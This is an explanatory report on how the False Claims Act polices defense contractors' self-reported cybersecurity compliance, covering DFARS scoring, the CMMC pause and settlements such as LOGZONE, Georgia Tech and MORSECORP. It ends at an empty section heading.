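# The False Claims Act as the check on contractors' self-reported cybersecurity

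## The law and the self-reports it stands behind

The False Claims Act (the Act) is a United States statute that prohibits knowingly submitting a false claim for federal money or causing someone else to submit one. Violators are liable for three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Most cases under the Act involve health-care billing or government contracts. Since 2021 the Justice Department has also used it against contractors that misstate how well they protect government information on their own computers.

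Most defense contractors report their own compliance with federal cybersecurity rules, and the Defense Department checks few of them before it pays. A self-attestation is a contractor's own statement that it meets a requirement, which the customer accepts without an outside check. The alternative is upfront verification, in which someone else checks the report before anyone relies on it. Where upfront verification is missing, the False Claims Act has to deter false reports with the threat that a contractor who knowingly misreports may later have to pay a great deal. Whether that threat keeps the reports accurate is a practical question for the Pentagon. It also bears on AI developers, who test their own models and report the results.

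### What the Act forbids

Congress passed the Act in 1863, during the Civil War, after suppliers had sold the Union Army sick mules, spoiled food and defective guns. The original law set damages at twice the loss. It also let a private person sue on the government's behalf, in what lawyers call a qui tam suit, and keep half of the recovery. Congress sharply restricted qui tam suits in 1943. In 1986, after a series of defense procurement scandals, it revived them, raised damages from double to triple the loss, and defined knowledge to include deliberately avoiding the truth.

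A case under the Act has four elements:

- There must be a claim, which is a request for federal money or property, and a subcontractor's invoice to another contractor can qualify when federal funds will pay it.
- The claim, or a statement that supports it, must be false, and in some circumstances a misleading omission is enough.
- The defendant must have acted with knowledge, which means actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether the statement was true, but not necessarily an intent to defraud.
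- The falsehood must be material, meaning that it had a natural tendency to influence the government's decision to pay.

Applying these elements to cybersecurity takes some work. Suppose a machine shop bills the Army for 500 brackets and delivers 500 sound brackets. The invoice is accurate on its face. Any falsehood was probably in the shop's earlier report on the security of the network where it keeps the Army's drawings. The government then has to connect that report to the invoice and show that the shop knew the truth or recklessly ignored it, and that the falsehood mattered to the Army even though it got its brackets. A shop that broke a security term of its contract without any knowing falsehood may owe ordinary contract damages but not triple damages.

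### What a defense contractor reports

A defense contractor's security duties come from standard clauses in its contract. These clauses are from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Defense Department's additions to the government-wide purchasing rules, and contractors usually refer to a clause by its last four digits. The basic duty is in DFARS 252.204-7012, or 7012, which requires a contractor to provide "adequate security" for the defense information it holds. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, this generally includes implementing NIST SP 800-171, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's list of 110 security requirements for contractor systems that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified government information that law or policy requires its holders to protect, and engineering drawings are a common example. Under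 7012, the contractor must also report cyber incidents, preserve images of the affected systems, and pass the same duties down to certain subcontractors.

Clause 7012 creates the duty but produces no score. The Department added scoring in late 2020 with clauses 7019 and 7020. Under 7019, a bidder that has to implement NIST SP 800-171 needs a current assessment on file, normally no more than three years old, before it can win the contract. The assessment produces a score between -203 and 110, where 110 means that every requirement is in place. The score goes into the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a Defense Department database. The contractor usually works out the score itself from its system security plan, which describes what a system contains and how the company meets each requirement. Under 7020, the contractor must give government assessors access to its premises, systems and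 staff if the Department decides to do its own assessment. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) is the Department's centre for such assessments.

JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* covers a class deviation, a standing permission to depart from the published purchasing regulations, that changed the rules on a group of clauses including 7012, 7019 and 7021. Newer contracts may therefore number or word some of these duties differently. The older numbers are still the useful ones for following enforcement, because cases involve contracts that are several years old.

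Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's programme of self-assessments and outside certifications, builds on these clauses. Its first phase began on 10 November 2025. The department, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, lists the phase's requirements on the programme's official page. A company that holds CUI must assess itself against the 110 requirements every three years and enter the result in SPRS. It may leave some requirements unmet at first if it meets them within 180 days. A company that holds only less sensitive contract information must assess itself every year against 15 basic requirements, with no such grace period. Both must affirm their compliance after each assessment, and the company with CUI must affirm it again every year or its assessment lapses.

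Under the CMMC rule, a senior official responsible for the company's compliance must affirm in his or her own name that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them. Clause 7021 makes this affirmation a term of the contract.

For the purposes of the Act, the affirmation is probably a bigger change than the self-assessment. Contractors already had to post a score, but they could leave it there for three years while their networks changed. Now a named official makes a new statement every year, and anyone who later doubts it can compare it with the state of the network on that date. In Phase 1, however, the same company still writes the security plan, grades itself on it and affirms the grade, with no one from outside involved.

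### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

The Justice Department turned its attention to such statements before CMMC took effect. On 6 October 2021 (the date given in McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*), Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco launched a programme to use the Act against cybersecurity fraud by contractors and recipients of federal grants. The department's announcement, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*, names three targets: knowingly providing deficient cybersecurity products or services, knowingly misrepresenting cybersecurity practices, and knowingly violating duties to monitor and report incidents and breaches. The Civil Division's Fraud Section leads the programme, which came out of a wider cyber policy review that Monaco had ordered that May.

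The Initiative made no new law. A contractor that misreported its security in 2020 could already be sued under the Act, but the department now announced that it would look for such cases and asked the public for tips. Monaco emphasized breaches, saying that companies had "chosen silence" because they believed hiding a breach was less risky than reporting it. The department also said that companies that spend money on the requirements should not be at a disadvantage against competitors that do not, which is a reason to pursue contractors even if they have had no breach.

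Monaco served under President Biden, and enforcement has continued since his administration ended. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that two affiliated aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million to settle allegations under the Act. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) calls this the largest cybersecurity settlement under the Initiative so far, and traces it to a whistleblower's qui tam suit. The allegations concerned missing controls, missing security plans, and assessments that the companies had failed to conduct and submit properly. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not identify any specific cyberattack or breach. The allegations were therefore much closer to the routine paperwork that every contractor with CUI has to produce than to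 the concealed breaches in Monaco's launch statement.

### The suspension of outside certification

Under the schedule given in the National Law Review, the second phase of CMMC would have begun on 10 November 2026. From then, a company would have needed a certificate from an accredited private assessor to win an applicable contract. Assessments by DIBCAC for the most sensitive work would have followed in November 2027, and the whole programme would have been in force a year later.

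On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (2026) suspended the second phase with immediate effect but left the Phase 1 self-assessments "firmly in place". It mainly cited the burden on smaller suppliers and a shortage of assessors. According to MeriTalk, the department said compliance was driving innovative companies out of defense work.

Two memoranda carried out the decision. According to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, they put all pending and future CMMC milestones "in abeyance until further notice". Under the Department of War's implementing memo, programme managers may ask bidders only for self-assessments. Officials were to amend open solicitations that already required outside certification, and to remove the requirement from signed contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification.

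A further memo, dated 3 September, made the suspension binding. John Tenaglia, the department's principal director for defense pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, issued it as a class deviation. According to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026), contracting officers follow the deviation in place of the CMMC rule in force since November 2025. MeriTalk reported that they must remove requirements for third-party assessments from active solicitations and existing contracts but keep the baseline security obligations. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* describes a slightly looser instruction, to work with the offices that set the requirements and "remove or revise" them. A class deviation does not repeal the underlying rule, so the department could presumably restore outside certification faster than it created it.

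The suspension did not change clause 7012 or the 110 requirements, but the department gave up its planned way of checking whether contractors meet them. During the suspension, it relies on self-assessments and what it calls select government-led assessments. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) adds that the department will meanwhile use a "Brilliant at the Basics" list of ten standards as a practical benchmark. A contractor could easily mistake meeting those ten standards for implementing the 110 requirements, which are what a company with CUI affirms.

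The Act now matters more as a check on contractors' scores, although its penalties and elements have not changed. From November 2026, an outside assessor would have caught some inaccurate scores before the government awarded the contract. Without that assessor, those scores will come to light later, through a government assessment, an incident or an insider, or not at all. Mondaq's *The CMMC Pause, Supply Chain Chokepoints* goes further and argues that the pause raises contractors' legal exposure, because the Pentagon now relies "entirely" on their self-attestations. That seems broadly right, but "entirely" is too strong because the government still assesses some contractors itself. A company that used the pause to fix its network, and reported honestly while doing so, would also be less exposed than before.

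Large prime contractors may also keep requiring certification from their suppliers even though the government has stopped requiring it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey from summer 2026 in which only 10.6% of subcontractors said their primes had paused CMMC requirements, while 76.6% had heard nothing from their primes about the pause. Among the primes themselves, 23.3% were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for subcontractors and 39.5% had not decided. About 78% of all respondents were either already certified by a third party or still working towards certification. The survey comes from Redspin, whose vice president is a lead CMMC assessor, so the firm has an interest in the results. It is also hard to know what the primes will eventually require, because so many suppliers had heard nothing. Still, the survey suggests that outside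 checking has become smaller in scale, voluntary and patchy, but has not disappeared.

How long this will last depends on a CMMC Reform Task Force that the department set up on the day of the suspension. The task force had 60 days to report, until mid-September, and public comments closed on 14 August. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* reports remarks that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made on 9 September. She said that more than 1,100 responses had come in and that over half of the respondents favoured the pause and some degree of reform. On the assessors' worry about how anyone would prove that contractors were following federal policy, she said, "This is still something that we need to resolve for." She also objected to certification itself because it checks a company at one point in time while security changes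 continuously.

By late October the task force had set out several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The fullest summary is in *CMMC Pause*, a digest of that reporting by the security vendor Hive Systems. The nearer-term steps are more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI by the government, and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Proposals that could take longer include giving credit for work under other security frameworks, changing the deadlines for fixing certain gaps, and moving to a newer revision of NIST SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. Hive Systems stresses that the department had approved none of these options.

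The pause was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November, eight days after Phase 2 should have begun. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told the members that he and the task force had both concluded that clearer marking of CUI offers the best chance of reducing the number of companies that have to pay for certification. MeriTalk's account of the hearing includes no restart date. Better marking would settle which companies need to protect what, but the department would still need a way to know whether they do, a question Davies had raised in September.

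## When a cybersecurity attestation is false

A security failure can turn an accurate-looking invoice, like the machine shop's bill for 500 brackets, into a false claim in three main ways.

### Express statements, silence and false promises

An express false certification is an untrue statement that the contractor actually makes. A company makes one if it reports a perfect assessment score while its computers have no antivirus software. The statement does not have to be on the invoice.

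An implied false certification happens when a company bills the government without disclosing that it has broken a requirement. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). In that case, a mental-health clinic had billed Medicaid for counselling, using codes for particular services, but had not disclosed that some of its staff lacked the required qualifications. The Court held that an omission can make a claim false, at least where the company states something specific about its goods or services in the claim and the omission makes that statement a misleading half-truth. It did not decide whether a bare request for payment is enough. A contractor that invoices for 500 brackets states something specific about the brackets, but it is debatable whether the contractor also states anything about the network that holds the drawings.

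The third way is fraudulent inducement, where the contractor wins the contract with a false promise. Under DFARS 252.204-7008, a clause in defense solicitations, submitting an offer counts as a representation that the bidder will implement NIST SP 800-171. If the bidder does not intend to, all its later invoices may be false, even if they describe the work accurately, because the government might never have signed the contract had it known. A company that intended to comply when it bid but later ran out of money did not make a false promise.

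The express theory is the simplest for a posted score, because it only requires comparing the score with the state of the network on a particular date.

### How the score works

The Defense Department's scoring method, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces in full, starts at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement the contractor has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do.

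| Points subtracted | Number of requirements | Effect of leaving the requirement unmet | Most a contractor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI | 210 |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined effect | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect effect | 51 |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much the contractor has done | 10 |
| No value | 1 (the system security plan) | No score is possible | n/a |

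A contractor can therefore lose 313 points in all, which is why the lowest possible score is -203.

Suppose the machine shop has a system security plan and meets all but four of the requirements. It loses 5 points because it does not use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for any of its users, and another 5 because it does not scan its systems for vulnerabilities. It loses 3 points for keeping unencrypted Army drawings on its laptops and 1 for letting staff reuse old passwords. Its score is 110 - 14 = 96. If it also has no written plan for closing these gaps, it fails a fifth requirement and its score drops to 93.

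The shop scored 96 out of 110 even though two of its gaps are of a kind that the Department thinks could let an attacker take over the network. The database shows the score only as a total, so an official can't tell this shop from one that has missed 14 minor requirements.

The method gives no credit for unfinished work, except on multifactor authentication and encryption. Any other control the shop is still rolling out counts as unmet, even if there is a plan to finish it. If the shop turned on multifactor authentication only for its remote users and administrators, it would lose 3 points for that requirement instead of 5.

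A contractor without a system security plan gets no score, because there is nothing to assess. Under the assessment method, the assessor records that the assessment could not be completed and that the contractor has not complied with clause 7012. A company that posts a score without a plan, even a very low score, has reported the result of an assessment that no one could have carried out properly.

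eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the rule for CMMC assessments, keeps the same point values but is stricter about evidence. A company may count a requirement as met only if it has evidence that it satisfies every applicable objective, and drafts and working papers are not acceptable evidence. Its security plan must also be up to date.

### LOGZONE's perfect score

All four cases below settled without a court ruling on whether the defendant's statements were false, so they mainly show what the government is willing to allege.

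LOGZONE, a defense contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, settled in June 2026 over two Navy contracts. According to National Law Review, the government alleged that the company had reported a score of 110 and certified its compliance while knowing it had not implemented all the requirements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* reports that the Defense Contract Management Agency, the parent body of DIBCAC, gave the company a score of -170 in a later assessment.

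The gap between the two scores is 280 points. Even if LOGZONE had failed every requirement worth less than 5 points, and both of the variable ones completely, it would have lost only 103 points. The other 177 had to come from the 42 requirements worth 5 points each, so the government's assessors must have found at least 36 of them unmet. The 5-point requirements include limiting access to authorized users and protecting systems against malicious code. A generous reading of a few ambiguous words seems unlikely to explain that many failures.

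One weakness of the comparison is that a score describes a network only on the day of the assessment, so a company could in principle report 110 truthfully and then let its security decay. The government addressed this by alleging that LOGZONE had lacked important controls from May 2021 to March 2025, a period that covers most of the score's three-year life and extends beyond it. LOGZONE's case is still the simplest of the four, because the company and the government's assessors apparently scored the same thing and got very different results.

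### Georgia Tech's campus-wide score

The dispute at Georgia Tech was over what the score described. Two members of the university's cybersecurity team filed a qui tam suit in 2022, and the government took over part of it. The suit came to focus on the Astrolavos Lab, which develops ways to identify who is behind a cyberattack. The lab worked on an Air Force contract called EA and a later Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) contract called Smoke. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation, a university affiliate, signed both.

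The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) alleges that Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its whole campus in December 2020. The campus has hundreds of separate computer systems, and most labs run their own. The university's compliance team had therefore written and scored a model security plan, which described a lab that used all of the university's standard security tools. The head of the team testified that the team had assessed a "fictitious" environment. The official who approved the labs' real plans testified that nearly every one departed from the model. The Astrolavos Lab had never calculated its own score.

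The score of 98 was allegedly false because it rated a model that described no real system, while the database entry gave the scope of the assessment as "enterprise". It may well have been the right score for the model. A former senior official said she had warned colleagues that the government would take the number for the university's overall score.

According to the government, the lab's real position was worse. It had no system security plan until February 2020, more than three years after it started work on the first contract. It did not systematically run antivirus software, which the lab's director had called "a nonstarter", until December 2021. The three requirements that deal mainly with antivirus protection are worth 13 points in total, so a lab that failed all three could have scored at most 97, even if it met every other requirement.

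The university had let the lab rely on the campus firewall instead. The defense rules require a contractor to ask the Department's chief information officer to approve any substitute measure, and according to the complaint nobody asked. The lab's head of IT later learned that the firewall's antivirus feature had never been switched on.

The government used all three theories of falsity. The score was an express statement, and so was a form in the Smoke bid that certified compliance with the clause requiring an accurate score. The promise to implement NIST SP 800-171 supported an inducement claim. The government also relied on the roughly 57 invoices across the two contracts. Each included a general certification that the charges complied with the award documents, and none mentioned the security failures. According to Skadden's *DOJ Enters First Intervention in Cybersecurity Qui Tam* (2024),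 the government argued that these misstatements and omissions made the invoices materially false.

In a statement quoted in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Tech, affiliate GTRC hit with federal whistleblower cybersecurity lawsuit*, Georgia Tech said the government had told it that the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions, and that the government itself had publicized the findings. The university moved to dismiss the case in October 2024. Its motion, summarized in Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags*, argued that the security clauses did not apply because the work was "fundamental research", meaning research the university was free to publish. The motion also challenged materiality.

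If the lab held no CUI, clause 7012 did not require it to implement the 110 requirements, and clause 7019 did not require a score for the lab. The score of 98 would still have been for an imaginary system, but the government would have had trouble connecting that score to these two contracts.

The evidence in the complaint makes this defence look weak for the first contract. The lab's director marked slides for the project as restricted in distribution and wrote in an email that he could not share them with anyone outside the government offices in charge. When the contract was ending, the lab's IT staff exchanged messages about removing CUI from its machines, including one that listed eight machines that needed wiping.

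The second contract is less clear. As first signed in October 2022, it covered only fundamental research and did not limit publication. But DARPA had stated on a security form a week earlier that the contractor would receive, store or generate CUI, so the government's own documents conflicted. That November, after the lab had asked for access to restricted information, the parties amended the contract to add restricted work. The lab's director nevertheless signed a statement in August 2023 that the contract involved no CUI. The university's reading seems reasonable for the first month but much harder to defend after that.

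The government also had a fallback for the antivirus allegation. FAR 52.204-21, a separate government-wide contract clause, sets basic safeguards for any contract information not meant for public release, whether or not it is CUI. The government read the clause as requiring antivirus software. The clause would not have supported the allegation about the score.

The university also argued, according to Mondaq, that it had never expressly certified compliance with clauses 7012 or 7019 in connection with a claim for payment, and that its invoices made no specific representations about the goods or services. This argument would matter to contractors that do hold CUI, and it concerns the question that *Escobar* left open. The government could answer that the university had certified on every invoice that its charges were in accordance with the agreement, which included the security clauses. But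 if such a general certification covers every clause in a contract, then any known breach makes the next invoice false, and only the materiality requirement keeps the Act from applying to ordinary contract disputes.

No court has decided this for Georgia Tech. The government opposed each of the university's arguments, but Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) reports that the parties settled before the judge ruled on the motion to dismiss. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the research corporation "strictly denies" the allegations, and the government does not concede that its claims were unfounded. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the settlement suggests that the complaint was at some risk of dismissal. That may be right, but both sides also had the usual reasons to avoid the cost of a long case.

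### Penn State's dates and Illumina's products

A contractor can honestly report gaps in its cybersecurity and still make a false statement about when it will close them. Pennsylvania State University settled allegations in October 2024 involving fifteen contracts or subcontracts with ties to the Defense Department or NASA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. The local news report *Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims* explains that the assessments the university submitted between 2018 and 2023 showed that it had not implemented certain controls. The university allegedly misrepresented when it would implement them.

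A contractor that reports a score below 110 also gives a date by which it expects to reach 110. Georgia Tech, for example, gave the end of 2021. An official can use the date to judge whether a gap will close soon or persist, so a contractor with an embarrassing score has a reason to give an optimistic date.

A missed completion date doesn't necessarily mean the contractor's forecast was false when made, since equipment arrives late and budgets shrink. The government therefore needs some sign that the contractor didn't believe the date or had no basis for it. Besides a missed deadline, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, alleged that Penn State "did not adequately develop and implement plans of action" for the deficiencies it had found. A completion date is difficult to defend as an estimate if the contractor had no real plan for meeting it. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations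 of a Litany of Lyin’* (2024) warns contractors that failing to pursue or document such a plan is a source of liability.

In addition to its claims about the remediation plans, the government alleged that Penn State had used an outside cloud provider that did not meet the contractual requirements, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cyber Whistleblower Leads to DOJ Civil Settlement* (2024). Whether a provider meets such requirements is a present fact, which is much easier to check than an intention. Penn State said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

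Illumina, which sells genomic sequencing systems, settled in July 2025 over allegations about the software in machines it had sold to federal agencies. The case involved no assessment score and did not concern the security of the company's own network. National Law Review's *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities* (2025) lists allegations that Illumina failed to build security into the design and monitoring of its software, gave product security too few resources, did not correct design features that created vulnerabilities, and falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards, including some from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

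The last of these is an express false statement. The others are closer to the sale of defective guns in the Civil War, since part of the complaint is that the government got a worse product than it paid for. The government asserted that the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". That follows if the falsehood is in what the seller said about the product, because the statement is true or false on the day of the sale, whether or not a breach follows.

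However, a vulnerability alone is weak evidence that a seller's claim was false. Almost all complex software has vulnerabilities, and a seller who ships an unnoticed flaw hasn't misrepresented anything unless they promised flawless software. The government's case was stronger because it combined the vulnerabilities with the alleged lack of an adequate system for finding and fixing them, and with the seller's claim to follow recognized standards. Even so, "we follow ISO standards" is much more open to dispute than "our score is 110", because it doesn't specify which standard, which products it covered, or whether anyone had checked.

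### When assessors disagree

Many of the 110 requirements have plain answers, such as whether the machine shop encrypts its laptops. Others use words such as "periodically" or "in a timely manner", which two competent assessors could apply differently. Suppose the shop installs security updates once a month and considers that timely, but a government assessor thinks the limit is two weeks. The shop reports a score of 110 and the assessor gives it 105. The assessor may have the better view, but the shop's report looks like a difference of opinion.

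An organisation's own choices can remove some of this vagueness. The requirement to update a system security plan "periodically" gives no interval, but Georgia Tech had interpreted it as yearly. Under NIST's guidance, an assessor checks that the organisation has defined a frequency and is keeping to it. The government could therefore judge the lab's plan, which had no substantive update after February 2020, against the university's own interval.

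The scoring method leaves further room for judgment over exceptions. A contractor may count a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency", such as when a software patch invalidates an encryption tool's certification, if it has a proper plan for fixing the problem. The method sets no time limit, only a standard of reasonableness. A contractor may also count a requirement as met despite some permanent exceptions, such as a specialized machine that cannot run a required control, if it describes them in its security plan. After a government assessment, the contractor has 14 business days to offer more evidence or rebut the findings. The Department evidently expects some honest disagreement, and a lower score from its assessors does not by itself prove that the contractor's score was false.

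Disputes over CUI are harder, because they decide whether the requirements apply at all. A missing marking does not settle the question, since clause 7012 also protects information that the contractor itself collects or develops for the contract. In the Georgia Tech case, the government's position was that this information is protected whether or not anyone has marked it. For some technical information, the contractor must judge whether it would qualify for a restrictive distribution statement if someone released it, which is difficult for a five-person machine shop.

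The significance of a missing marking depends on who created the document. If the Army sends the shop an unmarked drawing and nothing in the contract identifies it as protected, the shop can fairly argue that it was reasonable to treat the drawing as ordinary. But if the shop's own engineer produces a detailed drawing of a missile part under a contract that says such work is CUI, the shop itself failed to mark it. An email in which the engineer tells colleagues not to share the drawing would make the shop's position worse, much as the lab director's emails did for Georgia Tech.

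The boundary of the system can change a score more than any single requirement. A company may legitimately keep all its CUI on a small, well-protected network and report a score of 110 for that network, even if its other computers are poorly secured. The report becomes false if staff routinely open the same files on computers outside the boundary. The 2020 plan for Georgia Tech's lab covered its servers and one laptop, but left out most of the desktops and laptops that people used to reach those servers. The lab's head of IT conceded in testimony that this "wasn't correct". The case would be weaker if the outside computers could display a protected file but never store it, and assessors disagreed about whether those computers belonged inside the boundary.

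The assessment boundary determines which machines count, so a single disagreement about it can produce a very large gap between two scores. If the assessor includes fifty neglected laptops that the company left out, the company may fail dozens of requirements at once. A large gap is therefore strong evidence of falsity only if both assessors scored the same system. Nothing in the government's account of LOGZONE suggests a dispute over the boundary.

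Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how to treat contested professional judgments under the Act, mostly in cases about whether hospice patients were terminally ill. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit held that a reasonable disagreement between medical experts cannot by itself make a doctor's judgment false. The government must also show, for example, that the doctor never looked at the patient's records, did not believe the judgment, or reached one that no reasonable doctor could have reached. In *Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020), the Third Circuit held that a claim can be false without an objective falsehood, and that conflicting expert opinion can be evidence that it was false.

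The Eleventh Circuit's approach applies fairly well to security scores. A contractor that examined its network and adopted a defensible reading of "timely" has given an opinion, and a stricter assessor's disagreement does not make that opinion false. A contractor that posted 110 without doing an assessment has no opinion to defend, and one that claimed to run vulnerability scans when it owned no scanner has misstated a fact. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the contractor with the defensible reading could still face a trial on falsity and would have to rely more on showing that it did not act knowingly. Having written its interpretation into the security plan before posting the score would help the contractor in either court.

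## What the contractor must have known

Reporting a false score does not by itself violate the Act. The government must also prove that the contractor acted knowingly, and in cybersecurity cases the evidence of this usually comes from what people inside the company had heard about its network.

### Three forms of knowledge

In the leading case, *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court defined the three forms of knowledge that the statute lists. Actual knowledge means the defendant was aware that the statement was false. Deliberate ignorance means the defendant was aware of a substantial risk that it was false and intentionally avoided finding out. Reckless disregard means the defendant was conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim was false and submitted it anyway.

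Suppose the machine shop reports that it encrypts the Army's drawings on all its laptops, but it doesn't. If the owner knows this, the shop has actual knowledge. If the owner has heard that the new laptops arrived without encryption and tells the technician not to check them until the score has been posted, that is deliberate ignorance. If the owner has heard the same thing and posts the score without further thought, that is probably reckless disregard. But if the technician checked the laptops, misread a settings screen and told the owner that encryption was on, the shop made an honest error. A more careful technician might have caught it, which would make the shop negligent, but negligence is not enough for liability under the Act. An AI developer that misreported a test result because of a bug nobody had noticed would have the same defence.

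The boundary between negligence and recklessness is less settled than these examples suggest. In some areas of civil law, a person is also reckless if they miss a risk so obvious that they should have known about it. The Court left open whether the Act covers this kind of recklessness. ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger* criticizes the Court for giving lower courts no guidance on how to decide, on the facts, whether someone recklessly disregarded a risk. Whether the Act covers missing an obvious risk could decide a case against a small company that posts a score of 110 with no antivirus software, if the owner claims never to have thought about the subject and the jury believes it.

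Another difficulty is that a company knows things only through its people. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government cannot prove knowledge by combining pieces of innocent information held by different employees. If the technician knows that the laptops are unencrypted but has never seen the score, and the official who affirms the score knows nothing about the laptops, the government would have to look for someone who knew both facts, or for signs that the official had avoided asking.

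### The pharmacies' prices

SuperValu and Safeway, the defendants in the 2023 case, ran pharmacies that billed Medicare and Medicaid. The programmes often limited payment to a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. After Walmart began selling many generic drugs for $4 in 2006, SuperValu matched competitors' prices on request and Safeway offered a discount membership. Both kept reporting their higher retail prices to the programmes. According to the whistleblowers' evidence, Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug, but reported prices as high as $108.

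The whistleblowers also had evidence of what the companies believed. A middleman that administered drug benefits told both companies in 2006 that "usual and customary" referred to the discounted prices. In emails, SuperValu executives called their discount programme a "stealthy approach".

The appeals court had treated this evidence as irrelevant. It reasoned that a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail price, so the companies could not have acted knowingly, whatever they thought. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. It held that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim, and that a defence lawyer's later interpretation does not change that. The Court did not decide whether the companies had believed their claims were false, and sent the cases back.

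The Supreme Court illustrated the point with a road sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver who sees only the sign may not know the limit. But if a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, and the other cars are all going 48, the driver can't defend going 80 by saying that someone else might have understood the sign differently.

The companies also argued that they had at most misstated the law, which traditionally does not count as fraud. The Court answered that a plumber who falsely says his work complied with state law is also making a claim about the pipes. A score of 110 similarly implies facts about the contractor's network that the government can't see for itself.

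### An unclear security requirement

Clause 7012 also has an ambiguous phrase. A contractor that keeps protected defense information with an outside cloud provider must ensure that the provider meets security requirements "equivalent" to the Moderate baseline of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets security standards for government cloud services. The clause does not explain what makes a provider without FedRAMP authorization equivalent. The Defense Department published a detailed definition only at the turn of 2024, several years after contractors started working under the clause.

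Suppose that in 2021 the machine shop stored the Army's drawings with a provider that had no FedRAMP authorization. The owner compared the provider's list of its controls with the baseline and honestly concluded that the provider's security was equivalent. Even if the owner was wrong, the shop did not act knowingly. Suppose instead that the provider had warned the owner that its standard product did not meet the baseline and that defense customers needed a different version. If the owner believed the warning and kept the cheaper product, the shop could not defend itself by arguing that "equivalent" is vague, even if its lawyers later found a reasonable reading that covered the standard product.

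Ambiguity in a requirement still helps an honest contractor, because a jury will more readily believe that someone misunderstood an unclear phrase than a clear one. But customers, vendors and consultants often advise contractors on what an unclear requirement means, and each piece of advice makes a claimed misunderstanding less plausible.

### MORSECORP's two scores

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle cybersecurity claims over its contracts with the Army and Air Force. Unlike Georgia Tech and Penn State, it admitted the main facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* lists them.

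From January 2018 to January 2021, the company did not have a consolidated security plan for each of its systems. In January 2021, it reported a cybersecurity score of 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually -142, but the company left the 104 in the Defense Department's database until June 2023. The government had subpoenaed it about its cybersecurity in March 2023.

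The proof of knowledge rests on the consultant's finding and the eleven months in which the company did not correct its score. Until July 2022, MORSECORP could have said that it believed the score of 104. The 246-point gap shows that the score was badly wrong, but not that anyone at the company knew this when they posted it. However, the company lacked proper plans until the month it reported that nearly perfect score, so it may not have checked very much. That would support an argument for reckless disregard, although the admitted facts don't settle it. After July 2022, the company had a specific number from a consultant it had presumably hired to determine the score.

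The subpoena adds little to the evidence of knowledge, because it came eight months after the consultant's warning. It mainly weakens the argument that the company would soon have corrected the score on its own.

MORSECORP also admitted that it had not fully implemented the 110 requirements until February 2023. It therefore seems to have spent the months after the consultant's warning fixing its network while leaving the old score in place. The repairs helped protect the Army's information, but an official who looked the company up that autumn would still have seen a score of 104. A contractor in this position can reasonably take a few weeks to check a consultant's work, but nothing in the admitted facts suggests that MORSECORP disputed the finding.

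The company admitted the dates and the scores, but it did not admit knowing that its invoices were false. The government alleged that the company knew, and would have asked a jury to infer this from the dates. It could have made a similar argument against ILC Dover, whose consultants had told the firm that dozens of controls were missing, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026).

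### Companies that avoid looking

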